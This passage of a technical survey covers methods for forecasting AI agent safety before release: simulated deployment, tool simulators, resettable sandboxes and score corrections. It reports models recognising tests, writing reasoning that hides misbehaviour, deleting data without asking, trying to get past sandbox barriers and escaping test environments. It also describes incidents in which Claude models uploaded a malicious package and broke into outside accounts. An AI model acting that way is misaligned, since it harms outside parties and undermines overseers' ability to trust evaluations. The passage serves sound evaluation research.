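Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated the simulated turns differently from how ChatGPT does. They have since fixed the software. This is good news for the method because engineers can improve an environment, but nobody can collect real conversations with a model before people use it.

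Off-policy prefixes may still be harmful. The 2.5 comes from one release, in which GPT-5.4 continued chats with a closely related model, and older prefixes gave worse forecasts. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat simulation still correctly predicted, 63.9% of the time, which of two models would misbehave less, so researchers without access to a company's logs can still learn something this way.

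For the GPT-5.6 system card, a safety report published with the model, OpenAI repeated the environment check by having GPT-5.5 continue its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. To forecast changes, OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 in the same simulation, so that any distortion affecting both models equally cancels out.

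OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. The method's main attraction is that its forecasts can be proved wrong, but this is only possible if the developer keeps measuring in the same way until the results are in.

### Can the model tell?

Real prefixes also make a test harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways.

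| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model's reasoning mentions grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The traditional tests included coding problems, mathematics questions and scenarios that tempt a model to deceive. Many were recognizable as tests from their format, such as an exam-style question. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

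All three rates were slightly lower in the simulation than in real use. A reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because models start to treat the situation as a possible test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. Agents that rely heavily on tools will encounter these events much more often than chatbots.

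### Resuming coding agents

A coding agent's run can't be resumed from the prefix alone, because the agent's next actions depend on files, servers and other services. OpenAI also can't test an unreleased model on live systems, since it might damage them. Williams and colleagues therefore used a tool simulator. They took about 120,000 recorded runs from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, all with the complete code saved. GPT-5.5 redid the final turn of runs by GPT-5.4, and another copy of GPT-5.4 generated the tools' responses.

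The simulator had four aids:

| Aid | How it helps |
|---|---|
| The original run | If the new model makes the same call, the simulator can return the same result, including failures such as a lost connection |
| The code as it then stood, in a container | The simulator can run a command on the code and return the real output |
| A database of calls and replies from other runs | The simulator can see what a particular tool's replies usually look like |
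| Read-only access to network services | The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned |

With the second aid, the simulator is partly a sandbox, because some commands really run.

To test realism, Williams and colleagues showed a discriminator based on GPT-5.4 the prefix and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the aids, it chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Each aid they tested individually also helped.

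That result depends on the discriminator, which Williams and colleagues tried to make strong. Over eight rounds, they alternated between improving the simulator's instructions and the discriminator's. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the discriminator, the simulated version won 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The discriminator may also have detected differences in how the two models work, which would lower the win rate even if every tool result were perfect.

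A simulated tool result can be convincing but wrong, which can hide misbehaviour. Suppose the agent changes a payment function and runs a test that needs an outside service. The simulator returns a passing result, but the real test would have failed. The agent then reports success, and the judge sees an honest report. In the real system, the agent would have had to deal with the failure, and agents often misbehave after unexpected failures.

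Comparing rates of misbehaviour gives better evidence. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.4 redid the final turns of its own runs, the rates were "just about" within the error bars of the real ones. But this is the easiest case for the simulator, because a model that continues its own run is likely to repeat many of the original calls, whose results the simulator already has.

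A later release, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a harder test. In the simulation, it took severe actions more often than GPT-5.5. Severe actions are those that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model. This supports the forecast, but some of the prefixes came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so they were closer to on-policy than they would be for an entirely new model.

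The most recent results are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks. The judge flagged severe actions in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from several models. The close match between real and simulated chats evidently doesn't extend to every agent.

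OpenAI reports that Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol after tasks in which either model voiced awareness of being tested were removed. Removing those tasks helps, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The judge also relies on the model's written reasoning, and Astra's reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does. The judge could therefore have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour, making the improvement look larger than it is.

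### When the new model leaves the recorded path

The simulation regenerates only one turn of each run. If it starts after the refund customer has agreed, the old model has already looked up the right order and asked for consent, so a new model that tends to skip asking for consent can't make that mistake. If it starts from the customer's first message, the new model can make the mistake, but the run ends before the customer reacts or the mistake affects a later turn.

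In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. This is a reasonable argument for forecasting chats one turn at a time, but a weaker one for coding agents, which leave behind changed files and running processes that later turns depend on.

Even within one turn, a new model may do something the old one never tried. Suppose the old model issued the refund and then looked up the order, which the shop listed as "refunded". If the new model looks up the order before issuing the refund, the simulator might return the recorded "refunded" result. The new model would then stop, having concluded that the customer already had the money.

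For code, the container prevents many errors of this kind because commands run on the files as the new model has left them, but it can't do this for an outside service. With read-only access, the simulator reads the service's current state, which may differ from its state during the original run and won't include any change the new model is supposed to have made.

This is a serious weakness for safety testing, because evaluators are most interested in runs where a new model does something its predecessor would not have done, such as searching for a password after a server refuses access. The simulator has to invent the most in those runs because the original results help least. It could perform poorly on them and still have an overall win rate of 49.5%, since ordinary runs far outnumber them. A separate win rate for runs in which the new model's calls differ from the recorded ones would show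 whether this is happening.

Sampling ordinary use also misses rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, but a popular chatbot would soon produce it in real use. To find such failures before a release, developers still need tests designed to provoke them.

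## Running agents in resettable environments and checking shortcuts against them

A tool simulator has to invent the most when an agent does something unexpected. An executable sandbox runs an unexpected call like any other, and the result depends on what the agent has already done. But the evaluator has to build the sandbox, return it to the same state before every run and isolate it from real systems.

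### The cycle of a run

For the refund task, the cycle has five steps:

1. Build a working copy of the shop, with a database, an order lookup and a refund tool that checks each request before it changes anything.
2. Load the initial state, in which order 118 arrived 12 days ago and has no refund.
3. Let the agent work. Every call reads or changes the database.
4. Compare the final database with the expected one, and check the log for steps that leave no trace there, such as asking for consent.
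5. Restore the initial state.

Nobody has to prepare the environment's replies. The second order lookup now returns "refunded", an agent that asks for order 181 gets order 181, and a second refund fails if the shop's rules forbid it.

Without the reset, order 118 would already have a refund when the next agent started. That agent might fail because of the earlier refund, or pass without doing anything.

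Results from a copied environment are only as accurate as the copy. If the copied refund tool accepts requests that the real shop would reject, it misleads the agent just as a mock would.

### How ClawsBench checks its copies

*ClawsBench* has copies of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack. Each copy is a separate program with its own SQLite database, stored in a single file. The agent sends each copy the same requests it would send to the real service.

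To check the copies, the benchmark's designers recorded 169 requests and replies from real accounts. They compared these with the copies' replies, looking at which fields each reply contained, the type of value in each field and what the request had changed. They also wrote 328 automatic tests to catch new differences.

The comparison exposed 11 recurring kinds of bug, which the designers fixed before they tested any agents. The table describes five of them.

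| Bug | What the copy did | What the real service does |
|---|---|---|
| Too much detail after a change | Returned the whole object | Returns a few fields |
| Empty fields | Included the field with an empty value | Leaves the field out |
| Too much detail in lists | Returned every item in full | Returns shorter items |
| Wrong side effects | Followed a wrong rule about what else changes | Follows its own rule |
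| Fixed values | Returned a stored value | Calculates the value at each request |

An agent can usually cope with an extra field. Wrong side effects and fixed values do more damage during a long run, because later replies no longer match what the agent has done. For example, if a copy stored a mailbox's unread count instead of calculating it, the count would be wrong as soon as the agent opened an unread message. These two kinds were the rarest of the 11.

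The designers also documented 65 quirks of the real services, which should help anyone who updates the copies. The copies implement 189 of the 248 methods in the real services' specifications, including only 45 of Slack's 83.

The grader compares the databases after each task with a snapshot taken before it. Scores on the 24 safety tasks range from −1 to 1. Harmful actions, such as forwarding confidential data, score below zero, and an agent that does nothing scores zero. A separate measure, the share of safety runs that score at least 0.8, distinguishes careful agents from inactive ones.

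A small flaw in a sandbox can still affect the results. The copies displayed a warning that authentication was disabled. In one agent program, OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 refused to continue because of the warning in 39 runs across 21 tasks. In OpenAI's Codex, the same model continued despite the warning. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of unsafe actions among the six models in OpenClaw (7%, compared with up to 23%), and the designers attribute this partly to its refusals.

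The copies also have no rate limits, delays or other simultaneous users. The designers' checks are good evidence that the copies behave like the originals, but the designers acknowledge that they can't confirm whether simpler copies would have produced different scores.

### Resetting computers, phones and websites

Tests of agents that use a screen have to reset more than a database. OSWorld runs each of its 369 desktop tasks on a virtual computer that starts from a stored image. A set-up script then puts the right files in place and opens the right programs. AndroidWorld runs its 116 tasks on an emulated phone, and each task comes with code to prepare the phone, check the result and clean up afterwards.

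Evaluators can't reset a live website that belongs to someone else, so they either test on it anyway or build a frozen copy. Testing on the live site shows how an agent handles the current web, but the site can change without warning, so two agents tested a month apart may face different pages. A frozen copy makes the comparison fair, but an agent that does well on it may fail on the real site after a redesign.

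In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) try to get some of both advantages. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions that imitate different periods of web design. An old version may have its search box at the bottom of the page, and a modern one may show pop-up advertisements. The 231 goals and the underlying data stay the same in every version, so the effect of the design is easy to see. Agents that worked from screenshots were more sensitive to design changes than agents that read the page as text. Text-based agents became brittle after training on only one version.

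Frozen copies can take up a lot of space. A copy of Wikipedia in WebArena, an earlier benchmark, needs 89 GB. Ishmam and Marino keep their copies small by using a simple server program and changing only the part of the site that the user sees.

Frozen copies are better for comparing models and for any task that changes data. A few read-only live tasks can show whether the agent also copes with pages that nobody designed for a test.

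### Starting in the middle of a run

Sometimes an evaluator wants to test only a late step, such as what an agent does after the customer agrees to a refund. A recorded prefix supplies the text of the earlier steps but not the state they created. Two methods provide both the text and the state without faking either.

An evaluator can start from a chosen step of an agent's run by replay or by branching. In replay, the evaluator resets the shop and repeats the agent's recorded actions up to that step. In branching, the evaluator saves a snapshot during the run and starts new continuations from it. Both methods keep the history on-policy and the database consistent with it.

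Replaying earlier actions needs little storage, but it takes longer to reach later steps and fails if the environment responds differently the second time. Restoring a snapshot is usually faster, but the snapshot has to include everything that later actions depend on, such as running programs and open browser sessions. OpenAI's saved copies of code, for example, preserve the files but not the state of outside services.

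Branching also shows how much of a single result was luck. Suppose an evaluator starts 20 continuations after the customer's agreement and 18 issue the right refund, so the agent succeeds about 90% of the time from that point. If it obtains the customer's agreement in 70% of its runs and fails the rest, its success rate on the whole task is about 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. This estimate assumes the snapshot is typical of the runs that get that far, so it is better to branch from several runs.

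### RETRACE and recovery from mistakes

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, use replay to test whether agents can undo a mistake, which recorded-history scoring can't show. Their procedure, RETRACE, works with OSWorld and a similar benchmark for Windows:

1. An agent attempts the tasks, and the software keeps the successful runs.
2. The software resets the computer and replays each run's actions three times. It keeps the run only if all three replays complete the task.
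3. It resets the computer again and replays the run up to a chosen step. The state at that step is the target. A copy of the agent then deliberately takes one or more wrong actions.
4. The agent under test gets up to ten actions to return to the target.
5. The software replays the rest of the original actions. The recovery counts if these actions complete the task and the screen had also matched the target.

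The replay in step 5 can detect damage that a screenshot doesn't show. If the agent has changed a hidden settings file, the screen may look right, but the original actions may no longer work.

On average, 64.4% of the candidates survived the three replays. The share ranged from 18% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld to 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Windows. Some replays fail because they get out of sync with the original, even though the software waits ten seconds after each action for the screen to settle.

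Three successful replays don't prove that a sequence always works. A sequence that works 80% of the time passes the filter about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). The filter also removes the tasks where timing matters most, so the results apply to unusually predictable tasks.

When the agents continued with the task after the mistake, they rarely returned to the earlier state. EvoCUA-32B, a model trained for computer use, did so less than 1% of the time. Telling the agents to return to the earlier state raised the recovery rate by about 18 percentage points on average. Bang and colleagues conclude that the agents can recover but don't normally do so.

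RETRACE measures whether an agent can undo its actions, which is only one way to recover, so the low rates don't show that agents can't correct mistakes. An agent that has typed the wrong word, for example, can replace it and move on, and has no reason to recreate the earlier screen exactly.

In another experiment, the software restored the earlier state itself. Bang and colleagues took 83 tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed and gave it five new attempts from various points in the failed run. Starting partway through worked better than starting over, especially when the model had only one or two attempts.

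The benefit was much less clear when agents had to restore the state themselves during a task. The success rate on OSWorld rose by 1.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.8 points for Qwen3.5-9B, but fell by 1.5 points for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and 3.3 points for EvoCUA-32B. Each figure comes from only two runs, and the results varied by up to 4.4 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

### Clocks, chance and outside services

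Restoring a database doesn't reset the sandbox's date. In the refund task, order 118 arrived 12 days before the snapshot. If the sandbox uses today's date and someone runs the test 19 days after the snapshot, the order will have arrived 31 days earlier, and the agent should refuse the refund. The evaluator has to set the sandbox's clock to the snapshot date or move all the dates in the database forward at set-up.

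If something happens one minute into a run, a fast model may already have finished while a slow one is still working. *EGOUSEBENCH* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by linking the clock to the agent's actions. Its agents use local copies of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps while receiving video from the user's point of view. Each step moves the video forward by eight seconds, however long the model takes to answer. This is fair to slow models, but it means the test can't show whether a model is too slow to be useful.

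Results vary by chance even when every run starts from the same state. Adding new tasks is usually a better use of money than repeating old ones, because attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. In a pilot for *ClawsBench*, the correlation between attempts at the same task was 0.48. With that correlation, five attempts at one task give about as much information about the average success rate as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.48) = 1.7 attempts at different tasks.

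A sandbox can only reset what it contains. If the refund goes through an outside payment company, the evaluator has to copy that company's service too, use its test system if it has one, or mock the service. Many evaluators drop such tasks instead. Bang and colleagues left out tasks that needed a Google Drive account or a proxy server, which made their tests easier to run but less like everyday computer use.

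Cost also limits how much researchers can test. To save money, Bang and colleagues used only 600 of the 1,912 OSWorld candidates that had passed the replay filter for GPT-5.4, and *ClawsBench* tested the expensive models in fewer set-ups.

### When isolation fails

An agent in a sandbox can do real harm if the sandbox is connected to the outside world. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four such incidents. In each, a Claude model had to find secret information on a fictional company's computer. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet.

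Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. A fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

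In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic treated the first three incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided this explanation was too generous. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1%. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

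Much of the evidence comes from branching the transcripts, where Anthropic restarted the models at chosen points, sometimes after editing what they had just seen. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention the possibility, but didn't clearly change its actions. A plain statement that it had reached a live system stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. A reminder of which systems the task covered stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the latest message, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

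Branching also showed that the research model may have stopped the attack by chance, because it continued the attack in most of the other branches. One run in which a model behaves well is therefore weak evidence of how it usually behaves.

These experiments are limited because another Claude model simulated the tool results in the longer continuations. The restarted models also had their own earlier misconduct in context, which may have made them more likely to continue it.

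Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a full simulation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the newer models took these actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. The test therefore can't show how they would behave if they wrongly believed they were in a simulation.

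The evaluator should block outside connections and check the block from inside the sandbox before the run. Telling the model that it is in a simulation does not replace this isolation, and may make a failure worse by leading the model to dismiss signs that its surroundings are real.

Agents also look for ways around the barriers. In *ClawsBench*, some tried to open the databases directly instead of using the services. File permissions stopped them, and none of the 7,224 runs got past the barriers. But according to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of a different isolated test environment.

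Isolation can't help when the test requires internet access. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model also took unauthorised actions. Such tests need a person or program that can stop the agent's actions before they take effect.

### Correcting a mocked score with full runs

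Because executed runs are expensive, an evaluator may want to mock most tasks and use a small number of full runs to correct the score. Suppose an agent passes 72% of 1,000 mocked tasks. The evaluator then takes 100 other tasks and runs each one both ways:

| | Passes when executed | Fails when executed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes when mocked | 58 | 15 | 73 |
| Fails when mocked | 3 | 24 | 27 |
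| Total | 61 | 39 | 100 |

On these 100 tasks, the mocked score is 73% and the real one is 61%, so the mock adds 12 points. The corrected score for the large set is:

0.72 − (0.73 − 0.61) = 0.60

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduces this correction to combine a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. For example, researchers can use it to estimate deforestation from satellite images when they have checked only some of the places. Here the executed runs are the trusted measurements and the mocked results are the predictions.

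The correction works because 0.72 and 0.73 both estimate the agent's mocked success rate. On average they cancel, which leaves the executed success rate.

The standard error has two parts, one for the correction and one for the large mocked set:

1. For each of the 100 tasks, subtract the executed result from the mocked one, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The difference is 1 for 15 tasks, −1 for three tasks and 0 for the other 82.
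2. The variance of these differences is 18/100 − 0.12² = 0.1656.
3. The variance of the 1,000 mocked results is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016.
4. The standard error is √(0.1656/100 + 0.2016/1,000) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points.

The 100 executed runs alone would give an estimate of 61%, with a standard error of √(0.61 × 0.39/100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. Adding the mocked runs therefore improves the estimate only about as much as 28 more executed runs would.

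The 95% confidence interval for the corrected score is about 52% to 68%. The uncorrected mocked score has a much narrower interval, about 69% to 75%, but it measures the wrong thing. Adding more mocked tasks would hardly narrow the corrected interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs. Even with an unlimited number of mocked tasks, the standard error would be about 4.1 points.

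The correction can also make an estimate worse. Suppose the totals were the same, but 25 tasks passed only when mocked and 13 only when executed. The corrected score would still be 60%, but its standard error would be 6.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the executed runs alone. For the correction to help, mocked results have to match executed results on individual tasks as well as on average.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the mocked results a weight, λ:

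estimate = executed score + λ × (mocked score on the large set − mocked score on the pairs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the mocked runs. The best λ depends on how closely the mocked and executed results agree. In the first example, the best λ is about 0.61, which gives an estimate of 60.4% with a standard error of about 3.9 points. In the example with less agreement, the best λ is about 0.16, and the standard error is 4.8 points instead of 6.2.

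Robotics researchers face the same choice between cheap simulations and expensive real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies the correction to robots in a method called SureSim. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), SureSim was no more precise than real trials alone when simulated and real outcomes were only weakly correlated.

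The paired tasks have to be a random sample of the same kind of task as the large set. If the evaluator picks the 100 tasks that are easiest to execute, the mock may look more accurate than it is. The evaluator also can't use the pairs to improve the mock and then reuse the old results to correct it. Every new agent needs its own paired runs, because a mock's errors depend on what the agent does.

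Some of the 18 disagreements may come from chance variation between attempts rather than errors in the mock. Running some of the tasks twice in the sandbox would show how much disagreement to expect from chance alone.

With the best weight, the 1,100 mocked runs in the first example improve the estimate as much as about 54 extra full runs, so they are worth the money only if a full run costs more than about 20 times as much as a mocked one. With 300 tasks in the large set instead of 1,000, the threshold falls to about 10 times. If full runs cost only five times as much, the evaluator should skip the mock and run more tasks in full.
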